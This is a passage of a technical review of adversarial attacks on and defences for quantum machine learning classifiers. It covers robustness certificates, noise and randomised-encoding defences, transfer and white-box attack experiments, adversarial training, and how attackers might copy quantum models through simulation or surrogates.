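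The attacks did better against classifiers trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, but still weakened at around two layers per qubit. A classifier with very few layers was already accurate on this task, so security would be the only reason to build a deeper one. Deep, highly entangling circuits may also be hard to train.

### Certificates for individual inputs

A defender may want a certificate of how much each input can change without changing its label. *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives one from the problem of telling two quantum states apart. A quantum classifier is a kind of measurement, so if even the best possible measurement often fails to distinguish two states, the classifier must often fail too. Its outcome probabilities for the two states therefore can't differ by much, and if one label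 is sufficiently more probable than the others for the original state, it remains the most probable for the altered state.

Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, give a simple version. If the two most probable labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the label is safe from any change that satisfies

1 − F < ½(√p₁ − √p₂)²

where F is the overlap between the original and altered states, equal to |⟨ψ|φ⟩|² when both are noise-free. For the one-qubit input 0.30 the probabilities are 0.913 and 0.087, and the right-hand side is 0.218. An attacker reaches that value by changing the input by 0.485, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The theorem of Dowling and colleagues guarantees safety only up to a change of 0.425. Weber and colleagues prove that with two labels their condition is the best possible, so nobody could certify more from the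 probabilities alone.

The defender can estimate these probabilities by running the classifier repeatedly, without knowing its circuit, and researchers have already done this on a superconducting processor. A defender who knows the circuit can calculate the exact safe distance by semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method. Guan and Ying put the worst case at N^6.5 steps for each rival label, where N = 2ⁿ, which is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for ten qubits. In both cases the certificate limits how far the quantum state can move, and the defender still has to convert this into a limit on pixel changes. With angle encoding, the conversion brings back the factor of √N.

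Other certificates come from adding noise. Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, use depolarisation noise, which replaces the state with a completely random one with probability p. This limits how differently the classifier can treat two similar states. For any two states within a distance τ, no outcome is more than e^η times as probable for one as for the other, where

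η = ln(1 + K(1 − p)τ/p)

and K depends on the measurement. If the winning label is more than e^(2η) times as probable as any other, no attack within τ can dislodge it. More noise makes η smaller, which strengthens the bound.

Depolarisation noise can strengthen the robustness bound this method proves without making the classifier harder to fool. If a classifier takes the sign of an average y, for example, the noise turns y into (1 − p)y, which has the same sign. Given enough runs to measure the average precisely, the same altered inputs fool the classifier with or without noise. Both attacker and defender need more runs when there is noise.

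*Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples Through Quantum Noise* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) analyses a defence that rotates each input qubit by a random angle. The certified distance for n qubits is (√B − 1) · tⁿ, where B is the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels and t is the minimum strength of the noise. With B = 9 and t = 0.5, this gives 0.25 for three qubits but only 0.002 for ten. The paper's three-qubit experiment sets t to zero, so the certified distance is also zero. The experiment shows that the noise did little harm to accuracy, but it gives no evidence about robustness.

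### Keeping the encoding secret

The protections above hold even if the attacker knows the classifier's design. *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* (Gong, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a protection that relies on a secret. Alice sends quantum data to Bob, who classifies them, and Eve tries to tamper with them on the way. Alice and Bob share a codebook of scrambling operations. Alice picks one at random and applies it before sending, and Bob reverses it on arrival.

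Eve doesn't know which operation Alice picked, so she can't tell what her changes will do once Bob has reversed it. Gong and colleagues prove that the gradients Eve would use to improve her attack become exponentially small as the number of qubits, n, grows, whatever the input and whatever circuits she and Bob use. The scrambling needs only about n² gates. For attacks that disturb qubits separately, they also propose secret error-correcting codes, and prove that nesting a number of codes proportional to log log n can keep the risk below a constant.

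Vanishing gradients hinder only attackers who search by gradient, and classical defences that hid the gradient often failed against adaptive attacks. This scheme has a better foundation because Eve lacks information, not just a usable gradient. Any fixed operation she applies acts like depolarisation noise when averaged over a suitable codebook, so she can make Bob's answer less certain but can't steer it towards a label of her choice.

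But the scheme protects only data that are already in quantum form. If Eve alters a photograph before Alice encodes it, Alice scrambles the altered image, Bob unscrambles it, and the classifier receives the image as Eve altered it. For the same reason, a secret codebook would not stop attacks that use patterned glasses or stickers on a road sign.

### If the attacker had a quantum computer

Dowling and colleagues prove robustness against "classically-armed adversaries", meaning attackers who can change the ordinary data before the defender encodes them but can't touch the qubits. The proofs don't restrict what kind of computer the attacker uses to choose those changes. Dowling and colleagues say that even an attacker who knows the ideal universal attack can't apply it if the circuit is chaotic enough and the encoding is local. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers*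 (Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates attacks on the input x from attacks on the encoded state.

A bound on the size of a change therefore applies equally to an attacker with a laptop and an attacker with a quantum computer:

| Protection | Main condition | What must stay secret | Does it hold against a quantum-equipped attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attacks (Dowling and colleagues) | The state moves by less than the size of the output | Nothing | Yes |
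| Local attacks (Dowling and colleagues) | Amplitude encoding and a large output, or random inputs and little scrambling | Nothing | Yes |
| Universal attacks (Dowling and colleagues) | The attacker can only rotate qubits separately, and the circuit is chaotic | Nothing | Yes, if the conjecture is true and she can't reach the qubits |
| Hypothesis testing (Weber and colleagues) | The altered state stays within the certified distance | Nothing | Yes, even if she alters the state itself |
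| Added noise (Du and colleagues; Huang and colleagues) | The altered state stays within the certified distance | For random rotations, the angles drawn | Yes |
| Randomised encodings (Gong and colleagues) | The attacker acts after Alice has scrambled the data | The scrambling operation chosen | Yes; the proof already gives her a quantum circuit |

All of these protections would still hold if attackers had quantum computers, but they give defenders a lasting advantage only if the quantum classifier is more robust than the best ordinary alternative. Ordinary classifiers can have certificates too. Randomised smoothing, for example, certifies ordinary networks by adding random noise to their inputs, and Weber and colleagues describe one of their own methods as a quantum generalisation of it. To show an advantage, researchers would have to compare quantum and ordinary certificates on the same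 images at the same accuracy, with the limits expressed as pixel changes.

Because these theorems hold whatever hardware the attacker uses, they can't explain the one-way transfer in the Melbourne benchmark, although Dowling and colleagues present their results as a theoretical foundation for that kind of evidence. The theorem on weak attacks protects a classifier equally from changes computed on an ordinary network and changes computed on the classifier itself. In the benchmark, QVC200 resisted changes computed on an ordinary network but not those computed on QVC200 itself at the same ε. The difference must come from the direction of the changes, but the theorem depends only on their size.

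A proof that attackers with ordinary computers are at a disadvantage would have to show that finding a damaging change is too hard for them. Dowling and colleagues leave open how much computation finding an attack takes, and suggest that future work could try to link the difficulty of fooling a classifier to the difficulty of simulating it. Until someone proves such a link, the case for an advantage that depends on the attacker's hardware rests on experiments.

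## Does the resistance survive other experiments and stronger attacks?

The resistance partly survives. In several experiments, as in the Melbourne benchmark, attacks computed on ordinary networks did little to quantum classifiers with amplitude encoding, but such attacks have fooled quantum classifiers with angle encoding. When the attacker works directly on the quantum classifier, accuracy falls in every experiment described here. In the broadest comparison, a weak attack hurt the quantum classifiers far more than it hurt an ordinary network.

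### Attacks transferred between ordinary and quantum models

In 2020, two years before the benchmark, Lu and colleagues tested transferred attacks, computed on ordinary networks, against a simulated quantum digit classifier. The attacks partly worked, even though the classifier used amplitude encoding.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024) tested two quantum classifiers on one task. One re-uploaded the pixels as rotation angles, and the other used amplitude encoding. The task used the same kind of four-symbol images as the tutorial by Wendlinger and Tscharke, chosen so that a person can tell which changes should alter the label. For example, adding a vertical bar to a minus sign makes it a plus sign.

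They compared these with a small convolutional network and with an ordinary model built to resemble the re-uploading circuit. The output of such a circuit is a sum of waves,

f(x) = Σ c_ω e^(iωx)

where the encoding determines which frequencies ω are available and the trained gates set the coefficients c_ω. The ordinary model, which they call a Fourier network, learns a shorter sum of the same kind directly:

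g(x) = Σ (a_w cos(wx) + b_w sin(wx))

All four models were almost perfectly accurate on unaltered images. Attacks computed on the Fourier network at ε = 0.1 cut the re-uploading classifier's accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The amplitude-encoded classifier stayed accurate against attacks from every other model, including the other quantum model.

But attacks computed on the amplitude-encoded classifier also failed against every other model tested. In the Melbourne benchmark, which used the same encoding, attacks computed on quantum classifiers fooled ordinary networks. Wendlinger and colleagues therefore confirm that the quantum classifier resists attacks computed on other models, but contradict the finding that its own attacks transfer to them. They also found that perturbations computed on this classifier were scattered across the whole image and looked little like a missing bar.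 The Melbourne team, by contrast, could see sleeves and trouser legs in theirs. The task may explain some of this, because a classifier can use almost any set of pixels to distinguish four symbols on a plain background.

El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues (2024), in *RobQuNNs*, found that attacks transfer in both directions between a convolutional network and a quanvolutional one. A quanvolutional network slides a small quantum circuit across the image in place of an ordinary filter. Their circuit reads a 2 × 2 patch at a time, with each pixel setting the angle of one of four qubits, and an ordinary layer turns the measurements into a label. Attacks computed on the convolutional network fooled the quanvolutional one about equally well whichever of five circuit designs it used. Attacks computed on the quanvolutional network also fooled the convolutional one, though slightly less well.

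Two other papers are closer to the benchmark. Anil, Vinod and Narayan (2024), in *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, looked for a single change that would fool a classifier on most images. Changes computed on an ordinary network transferred poorly to their amplitude-encoded quantum classifiers, but changes computed on the quantum classifiers worked well. As ε grew, the error rate levelled off near 50% with two labels and near 75% with four, as happens when a classifier gives every image the same label.

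Amplitude encoding makes this kind of attack possible because it rescales every input to the same length. If an attacker adds the same strong picture to every image, the rescaled images all resemble that picture. Anil and colleagues prove that a strong enough picture always succeeds, but for 256 pixels their formula requires one about 1,000 times the length of the original image. The practical evidence comes from their simulations, where much smaller changes were enough.

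Khatun, Karim and Usman (2026), in *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection*, tested a new amplitude-encoded design on all ten MNIST digits. Each of five added blocks applies its gates with a trained probability and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, much as the shortcuts in ResNet let data skip a layer. The blocks raised the accuracy of a 30-layer circuit from 65% to 80%, using 1,400 gates compared with about 8,000 for the benchmark's 200-layer circuit. Attacks computed on an ordinary network barely changed this accuracy even at high ε, while white-box attacks reduced it quickly. Khatun and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method, the simplest of the usual attacks. Usman also supervised the Melbourne benchmark, so the result extends that group's work rather than independently confirming it.

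| Experiment | Quantum model and encoding | Data | Direction of attack | ε | Accuracy before and after | Run on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Re-uploading, angle | Four symbols | Ordinary to quantum | 0.1 | Near 100%, then about 50% | Simulator |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Variational, amplitude | Four symbols | Both | 0.1 | Near 100%, then little change | Simulator |
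| El Maouaki and colleagues | Quanvolutional, angle | MNIST | Both | Several | Large falls both ways | Simulator |
| Anil and colleagues | Variational, amplitude | MNIST and FMNIST, two labels | Computed on the quantum model itself | Several | Error rises to about 50% | Simulator |
| Khatun and colleagues | Residual, amplitude | MNIST, ten digits | Ordinary to quantum | Several | 80%, then little change | Simulator |
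| Nakhl and colleagues | Five-qubit classifier | Squares and crosses | Ordinary to quantum | 0.1 | 95%, then 66.8% | IBM hardware |

Encoding predicts most of these results, with Lu and colleagues as the main exception. Training matters too. Wendlinger and colleagues criticise the Melbourne benchmark for leaving it out, and they found that their re-uploading classifier became easier to fool the longer they trained it. They measured this with a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a model's output can change for each unit of change in the input. For the re-uploading circuit, the bound grows with the trained weights that multiply the pixels:

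L = 2‖M‖ Σ ‖wⱼ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖

M is the measurement, wⱼ are the weights on the j-th encoding gate, and Hⱼ is the operation that generates the gate's rotation. The bound was 73 after 20 passes through the training data and 106 after 100 passes. Adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss lowered it to between 12 and 20, close to the convolutional network's 20 and the Fourier network's 25. The penalised classifiers resisted attacks from the Fourier network much better.

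None of these bounds is low enough to certify robustness. Changing all 256 pixels by 0.1 adds a vector of length 1.6, so even a bound of 12 allows the output to change by about 19, but the output is a measured average that can only range from −1 to +1. The bounds are still useful for comparing models. The comparison shows that two classifiers with the same quantum circuit can differ greatly in how well they resist transferred attacks, and that a defender can change that resistance with an ordinary training penalty.

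### Attacks computed on the quantum classifier

In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) ran white-box attacks on simulated nine-qubit classifiers. They used MNIST and AZ-Class, which contains Android malware divided into 23 classes by behaviour. Nine qubits can't hold a full input from either dataset, so they compressed each one to nine numbers for angle encoding or 512 for amplitude encoding. An ordinary trained layer then turned the nine measured averages into a label. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on the uncompressed inputs.

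On MNIST, projected gradient descent at ε = 0.01 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy only from 97% to 95%. A two-layer quantum classifier with angle encoding fell from 66% to 32%, and a 50-layer one with amplitude encoding fell from 93% to 22%. At ε = 0.1, every model was below 10%.

The malware results are less one-sided. Nowmi and colleagues report the share of its original accuracy that each model kept, and multiplying by that original accuracy gives these approximate figures:

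| Attack on AZ-Class | ε | Ordinary network | Angle, 2 layers | Angle, 50 layers | Amplitude, 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96% | 50% | 32% | 67% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.01 | 93% | 19% | 5% | 18% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.10 | 29% | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.15 | 12% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.01 | 93% | 19% | 4% | 15% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.10 | 10% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
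| Projected gradient descent | 0.15 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 0% |

Nowmi and colleagues say that the two-layer angle-encoded classifier beats the ordinary network on this data once ε reaches 0.1, and that even the 50-layer one does so under the fast gradient sign method at 0.15. Both claims compare how much of its original accuracy each model keeps. In actual accuracy, the ordinary network is well ahead of the two-layer classifier under the fast gradient sign method at 0.1, and ahead of the 50-layer classifier at every strength in the table. The two-layer classifier leads under projected gradient descent at 0.1 and above, but it correctly identifies only about one sample in seven at those strengths.

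Ratios make models with low original accuracy look better than they are. In a separate test, Nowmi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which half the labels were wrong. When they simulated the classifiers with noise, one had 333% of its original accuracy, but its original accuracy with noise was 4.9%, about what guessing among 23 labels would give.

The ordinary network also received every feature of each sample, while the angle-encoded classifiers received each sample compressed to nine numbers. Nowmi and colleagues attribute the gap in accuracy on unaltered data to this compression rather than to any weakness of quantum learning. Compression may also explain the gap in robustness, so an ordinary network trained on the same nine numbers would have been a better control.

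They attribute the collapse of amplitude encoding to small changes in the input causing large movements of the quantum state. This is hard to reconcile with the geometry in the previous section. The pixel values of a typical MNIST image form a vector of length about 9, and shifting all 784 of them by 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.28. The state then moves by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2. The ordinary layer after the measurement is a more likely cause, since it can have large weights that magnify small differences in the nine averages. The classifiers in the Melbourne benchmark had no such layer and chose the label directly from the measurements.

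El Maouaki and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about white-box attacks. Their quanvolutional network lost accuracy more slowly than a convolutional network under three gradient attacks, with an advantage of up to 60% at low attack strengths. The circuit that entangled every pair of qubits did best, and one with randomly chosen gates did worst. This time the convolutional network had the handicap, because El Maouaki and colleagues left its filters untrained to match the fixed quantum filters and trained only the last layer of each network. The quantum filters also produce averages between −1 and +1, whereas the convolutional filters have no upper limit on their output. A convolutional filter with a bounded output might have closed some of the gap.

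### Experiments on hardware

Ren and colleagues ran the best-known hardware test in 2022 on ten superconducting qubits. Their classifiers sorted medical scans and other data with up to 99% accuracy, but small computed changes to the inputs fooled them. In a demonstration on trapped ions in July 2026, an attack reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 1.07%. Random guessing among ten labels would score 10%, so a result near 1% suggests that the attack steered the classifier to wrong answers rather than just making its answers random.

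A 2025 benchmark of 20-qubit classifiers on a superconducting processor was more favourable to defenders. The researchers found the classifiers more robust than ordinary networks and attributed this to hardware noise. But as the previous section showed, uniform noise doesn't protect a classifier that runs enough times to give a precise average.

Noise also damages some classifiers more than others. Nowmi and colleagues simulated a 1% error rate per gate, without any attack. On MNIST, the accuracy of their two-layer angle-encoded classifier fell from 66% to 59%, while that of their 50-layer amplitude-encoded classifier fell from 93% to 10%, no better than guessing. Amplitude encoding has resisted transferred attacks better, but it is harder to run on a noisy machine.

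Except for the Melbourne group's five-qubit IBM test, in the table above, this hardware work concerns attacks computed with knowledge of the quantum classifier. Circuits of five, ten or 20 qubits are easy to simulate, so none of these three experiments could show what happens when a classifier's features are too hard for the attacker's computer to simulate.

### Adversarial training

One possible defence against direct attacks on quantum classifiers is to train them on attacked inputs, as Mądry and colleagues did with ordinary networks. Ren and colleagues did this on their superconducting processor, and the classifiers became significantly more robust. The training also improved robustness in the 20-qubit benchmark, where the improvement was traced to smaller gradients with respect to the input. Results from the Melbourne team's simulations of this training were less encouraging.

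Adversarial training needs more training examples when the attacks used in it are stronger, according to theoretical work by Georgiou and colleagues that El Maouaki and colleagues cite. It also requires a great deal of computing on quantum hardware, because the developer has to attack the classifier throughout training.

One backward pass computes the whole gradient of an ordinary network. On a quantum computer, each angle needs its own pair of shifted circuits, as in the one-qubit example. The re-uploading classifier of Wendlinger and colleagues has 768 angles that depend on the pixels, so one gradient takes 1,536 circuits, or about 1.5 million runs at 1,000 runs per circuit. A single pass through a very small dataset of 1,000 training images, attacking each with ten gradient steps, would take about 15 billion runs. A developer who can simulate the circuit doesn't need these runs, but then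 an attacker who learns the circuit can simulate it too.

The weight penalty that Wendlinger and colleagues used takes much less computation, because it needs no attacks during training. It adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared encoding weights, which stops the classifier from relying too heavily on individual pixels. However, attacks computed on the classifier transferred better to the ordinary Fourier network as the penalty grew stronger. Wendlinger and colleagues think this is because the penalised classifier learns more useful features, which other models share. If so, a defender who makes her quantum classifier more robust also makes it a better source of attacks on other models for anyone who obtains a copy.

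The adversarially trained ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues achieved 89% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The quantum classifiers of Nowmi and colleagues, which had no adversarial training, all fell below 10% at a third of that strength. No experiment described here compares adversarially trained quantum and ordinary classifiers of the same size and initial accuracy. A defender choosing between the two would need that comparison, and for now the evidence for the ordinary network is stronger.

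### Defences that only hide the gradient

In ordinary machine learning, many defences have looked strong until someone attacked them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that had just been accepted at a leading conference. Seven of them worked at least partly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

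An attack may be failing for lack of a good gradient if a one-step attack does better than a repeated one, a transferred attack does better than a white-box attack, or raising ε makes little difference. Some quantum results show similar signs.

In the malware table, the fast gradient sign method reduces the 50-layer angle-encoded classifier's accuracy to about 5% whether ε is 0.01 or 0.15, which is close to random guessing among 23 labels. Projected gradient descent reduces it to 1%. It seems that the single-step fast gradient sign method moves inputs to more or less random labels, while the repeated steps of projected gradient descent move them specifically to wrong ones.

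Waves in the circuit's output could cause this. If a circuit takes in a value 50 times, its output can oscillate up to 50 times as fast as it would if it took in the value once. Suppose the output is cos 40x and the label is its sign. At x = 0.025 the output is +0.54 and the slope is negative, so the attacker increases x. A step of 0.05 takes the output to −0.99 and the attack succeeds, but a step of 0.10 overshoots into the next wave, where the output is +0.28, and the attack fails. An attacker with ε = 0.10 could still make the successful change, but she has to take smaller steps to find it.

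The two-layer classifier is harder to judge because its waves are too slow for this explanation. Under projected gradient descent, its accuracy drops from 50% to 19% at ε = 0.01, then only to 13% when the attack is 15 times stronger. Nowmi and colleagues attribute the small second drop to angle encoding, which keeps each value on its own qubit and so limits interference between features. That may be right, but the small drop could also mean the attack has stopped working properly. Repeating the test with many random starting points, or with an attack that uses no gradients, would help distinguish these explanations.

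The quanvolutional results are open to a similar doubt. El Maouaki and colleagues conclude that their network is robust to direct attacks but vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models. An attacker with full knowledge of a classifier can also use transferred attacks, so her best attack is at least as strong as those. If the direct attacks did less damage at the same ε, they were not the strongest available, and the advantage over the convolutional network may be smaller than it appears.

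On real hardware, random measurement outcomes also make it harder for an attacker to estimate slopes. If she subtracts one measured average from another, the error is roughly √(2/N), where N is the number of runs for each average. If the true slope is 0.01, she needs about 80,000 runs at each setting to be reasonably sure of its sign. A classifier tested with fewer runs could look robust only because the attack had an unreliable estimate of the slope. Most simulations avoid this problem by computing the gradient exactly.

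No quantum defence described here has faced a test like that of Athalye and colleagues, in which outsiders design a separate attack for each defence. The 20-qubit benchmark comes closest for white-box attacks. The smallest successful changes the researchers found were within about 0.003 of the proven limit below which no attack can succeed, so weak gradients can't have made them miss a much better attack. This makes the benchmark's measurements more trustworthy, but they don't show how well an attacker would do without access to the quantum classifier.

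Resistance to transferred attacks needs a different adaptive test. In most of these experiments, the attacker trained a standard network and hoped that attacks built on it would also fool the quantum classifier. An attacker who knew that the target was a quantum classifier would instead look for an ordinary model that behaves as much like it as possible. Wendlinger and colleagues partly did this with the Fourier network, which has the same mathematical form as the re-uploading circuit. Attacks built on that network halved the re-uploading classifier's accuracy. They did not build a counterpart for amplitude encoding, where the resistance has held up best. A natural candidate would be an ordinary model that learns the score xᵀAx / xᵀx directly.

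## Can an attacker without quantum hardware copy the defender's model?

An attacker without quantum hardware can copy every quantum classifier in the experiments above, because none of them used more than 20 qubits at a time. To prevent this, a defender would need a larger classifier that the attacker could neither simulate nor imitate. Simulating a classifier requires its circuit and trained angles, which she might steal, while imitating it requires only its answers, which she can use to train a surrogate. Both methods produce an ordinary program whose gradient she can compute, so she can then run the white-box attacks that quantum classifiers have so far resisted poorly.

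### Simulating the circuit

The simplest simulator stores all 2ⁿ amplitudes and updates them gate by gate. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the memory it needs doubles with each added qubit:

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 20 | 1 million | 17 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 terabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 18 petabytes |

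*An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on a trapped-ion classifier. The attacker knows the trained model, runs projected gradient descent on an exact, noise-free simulation of it, and then tests the altered inputs on the real hardware.

The number of qubits a classifier needs depends on its encoding. With amplitude encoding, the quantum state has roughly as many amplitudes as the image has values, so anyone who can store the image can also store the state. A colour photograph of a million pixels has three million values and fits into 22 qubits, which take 67 megabytes of memory to simulate. Amplitude encoding has resisted transferred attacks best, but it is also the easiest to simulate. A defender could load two copies of the photograph into 44 qubits, which would take 281 terabytes to simulate, but the experiments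 above used far fewer qubits.

Angle encoding with one qubit per pixel would need 784 qubits for an MNIST image, and no computer could store that state in full. But an attacker may not have to. Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions*, review several methods that exploit structure in the circuit:

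- Tensor networks replace the full list of amplitudes with a chain of small tables, whose size depends on how entangled the qubits are. If two 100 × 100 tables per qubit are enough, 50 qubits take a million numbers instead of a quadrillion. This works for circuits with few layers, where entanglement has had little chance to build up.
- Stabilizer methods handle circuits made mostly of Clifford gates. Each gate outside that set can multiply the cost by four, so ten of them cost a factor of about a million and 50 a factor of about 10³⁰.
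- Pauli back-propagation starts from the final measurement and works backwards through the circuit, dropping terms that have become negligible. Noise makes more terms negligible, so a noisy circuit is often easier to simulate.

Noise can make a classifier easier to copy, which is a problem for defenders who hope the same noise will make it more robust.

### Fitting a surrogate to the answers

An attacker who doesn't know the angles may still know what kind of function the circuit computes. If a re-uploading classifier takes in a single feature x and encodes it L times with a standard rotation, its output is a sum of 2L + 1 terms. For L = 5 this is

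f(x) = a₀ + a₁cos x + b₁sin x + … + a₅cos 5x + b₅sin 5x

which has 11 unknown numbers. The attacker asks for the output at 11 evenly spaced values of x and solves 11 linear equations. Apart from measurement noise, she then has an exact copy of the classifier, including its gradient.

Nair and Ferrie (2025), in *Local surrogates for quantum machine learning*, describe this method, which they credit to Schreiber and colleagues, and give its cost. If outputs lie between −1 and +1 and the surrogate has T terms, the number of runs that guarantees an error of at most a, except with probability q, is

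(2T/a²) · (ln(1/q) + T ln 2)

With T = 11, a = 0.1 and q = 5%, this comes to about 23,000 runs. But with d features the number of terms is (2L + 1)ᵈ. Ten features encoded five times each give 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion terms, and the formula then gives about 9 × 10²² runs. At a million runs a second, that would take about three billion years.

This count can greatly overstate the attacker's work. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (Monbroussou, 2025), a doctoral thesis funded partly by the French defence company Naval Group, shows that many of the terms have exponentially small coefficients when the trained layers behave like random circuits. An attacker could ignore these terms and fit only the rest. Random Fourier features, an ordinary method, picks a manageable number of frequencies at random and fits their coefficients. The thesis also derives conditions under which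 this method fails to copy a quantum model.

Amplitude encoding is much easier to copy because of the simple form of its score, xᵀAx / xᵀx. An attacker who can read the scores can find A directly. An image in which only pixel i is lit has the score Aᵢᵢ. If pixels i and j are equally bright and the rest are black, the score is

(Aᵢᵢ + Aⱼⱼ)/2 + Aᵢⱼ

and subtracting the average of the two single-pixel scores leaves Aᵢⱼ. For 784 pixels she needs 784 single-pixel images and 306,936 pairs, or 307,720 queries in total. The same queries give her the matrices for all ten labels. Measurement noise would increase the number of runs per query, and a defender might notice so many nearly black images, though varied ordinary images would also do. The depth of the circuit makes no difference, because A has the same number of entries however complicated the circuit is. The size of the image does matter. For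 a colour photograph of a million pixels, A has about 4.5 trillion unknown entries, too many to find by querying, and the attacker would do better to simulate the 22 qubits if she could steal the circuit.

### How well have surrogates worked?

Liao, Du and colleagues (2025) reported the largest hardware experiment in *Demonstration of Efficient Predictive Surrogates for Large-scale Quantum Processors*. They built surrogates of a superconducting processor, using up to 20 of its qubits. They ran circuits with various rotation angles and trained an ordinary model on the measurements to predict the average results for new angles. One surrogate estimated the lowest energies of a family of simple magnets more accurately than the usual method of training on the processor itself, and it needed only 0.023% as many measurements.

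The surrogates take less work to build because they keep only terms that involve a few inputs at once. With 784 inputs that each enter once, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible terms, but only about 1.2 million involve two inputs or fewer. Liao and colleagues prove that such a surrogate predicts well if the output changes slowly enough or the processor is noisy enough, and that more noise reduces the number of examples the surrogate needs. They also cite earlier work showing that efficient surrogates for arbitrary circuits are unlikely to exist.

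This experiment did not involve an attack on a classifier. The guarantee for the magnet surrogate covers the average error over random inputs, but an attacker needs the surrogate to predict correctly how the output changes near particular photographs. A small average error doesn't ensure that.

Nair and Ferrie tried copying only a small region of the input space, which could suit an attacker because she can change each pixel by at most ε. They used surrogates of one to three qubits, then copied those with classical surrogates. Most of their targets were mathematical functions that stood in for a trained quantum model. The one-qubit surrogate failed to copy four of the 13 functions of two variables. For the other nine, it was accurate in small regions and got steadily worse as the region grew. An image of 784 pixels has far more variables, but an attacker can use a very crude local copy. If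 she treats the output around one image as linear, she can find the 785 unknowns with 785 queries. This gives her one step of the fast gradient sign method, as long as each answer is precise enough to show the effect of changing a single pixel.

An attacker may also succeed with a model that isn't trained to match the target's answers. In *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations* (2025), attacks computed on a 100-layer quantum classifier transferred strongly to a 200-layer one. Both were simulations, so an attacker could train her own quantum classifier on an ordinary computer and use it to compute attacks on someone else's. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who can't query the target. She trains an ordinary surrogate on similar data, as the attackers in most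 of the earlier transfer experiments did.

### Why trainable circuits are often simulable

A deep circuit with 50 or 100 qubits might be harder to copy, but the defender has to train it, and large circuits often have a barren plateau, a loss surface so flat that training can't make progress. In a typical case, the slopes shrink as 2^(−n/2), where n is the number of qubits. At ten qubits they are around 0.03, and about a thousand runs of the circuit are enough to detect one. At 50 qubits they are around 0.00000003, and detecting one takes about 10¹⁵ runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second.

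Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, argue that the known ways of avoiding this problem also tend to make the circuit simulable. They write the loss as

ℓ(θ) = Tr[ρ · U†(θ) O U(θ)]

where ρ is the input state, U(θ) is the circuit and O is the measurement. The expression measures the overlap between the input and the measurement traced backwards through the circuit. Both belong to a space of 4ⁿ dimensions, which is about 10³⁰ for 50 qubits. Two unrelated vectors in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero for nearly every setting of the angles, and the loss is flat.

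Designs that provably avoid the plateau keep the traced-back measurement inside a much smaller space. With free-fermionic circuits, for example, a suitable measurement on 50 qubits stays within 4,950 dimensions. But an ordinary computer can do the whole calculation in that smaller space. Cerezo and colleagues examined the widely used designs that have been proven to avoid the plateau and found the same pattern each time. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) gives quantum convolutional networks as an example. They avoid barren plateaus under certain conditions, and researchers have since shown how to simulate them.

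Some of these simulations first need a quantum computer to measure the input states or parts of the circuit, after which an ordinary computer can do the rest. An attacker with no quantum hardware can't take those measurements herself, and a classifier that returns only labels or scores may not reveal the same information. A model being "simulable" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that this attacker can simulate it, although she might get the measurements she needs by briefly renting a quantum computer.

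The argument has other gaps, most of which Cerezo and colleagues point out themselves. Their evidence comes from case studies and doesn't prove that every trainable circuit is simulable. Many of the results cover circuits with random angles rather than trained ones. A developer might start training from a well-chosen point in a small region with usable slopes, even if the rest of the surface is flat. Cerezo and colleagues also construct a circuit, which they call highly contrived, that has no barren plateau and that they don't know how to simulate.

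### Sorting models by what a thief could use

Masot-Llima and colleagues sort quantum models by two properties. A model is evaluatable if every function it can learn has an efficient classical description, so an ordinary computer could calculate the answers. It is also identifiable if an ordinary computer can work out the answers from the circuit's angles. Class 1 models have both properties, and Class 2 includes models that are evaluatable but perhaps not identifiable. Class 3 covers quantum circuits in general, including those with no known efficient description. The scheme shows what an attacker would gain from stealing a model and from querying it, although they did not design it for security.

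An attacker who steals the angles of a Class 1 classifier can run it on her own classical computer. Class 1 includes circuits with few layers and circuits with few non-Clifford gates.

In Class 2, the answers can be worth more than the angles. The main examples are "flipped" circuits, which apply the trained gates first and encode the data afterwards. If the encoding is simple enough, the output is

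f(x) = C₁T₁(x) + C₂T₂(x) + … + CₘTₘ(x)

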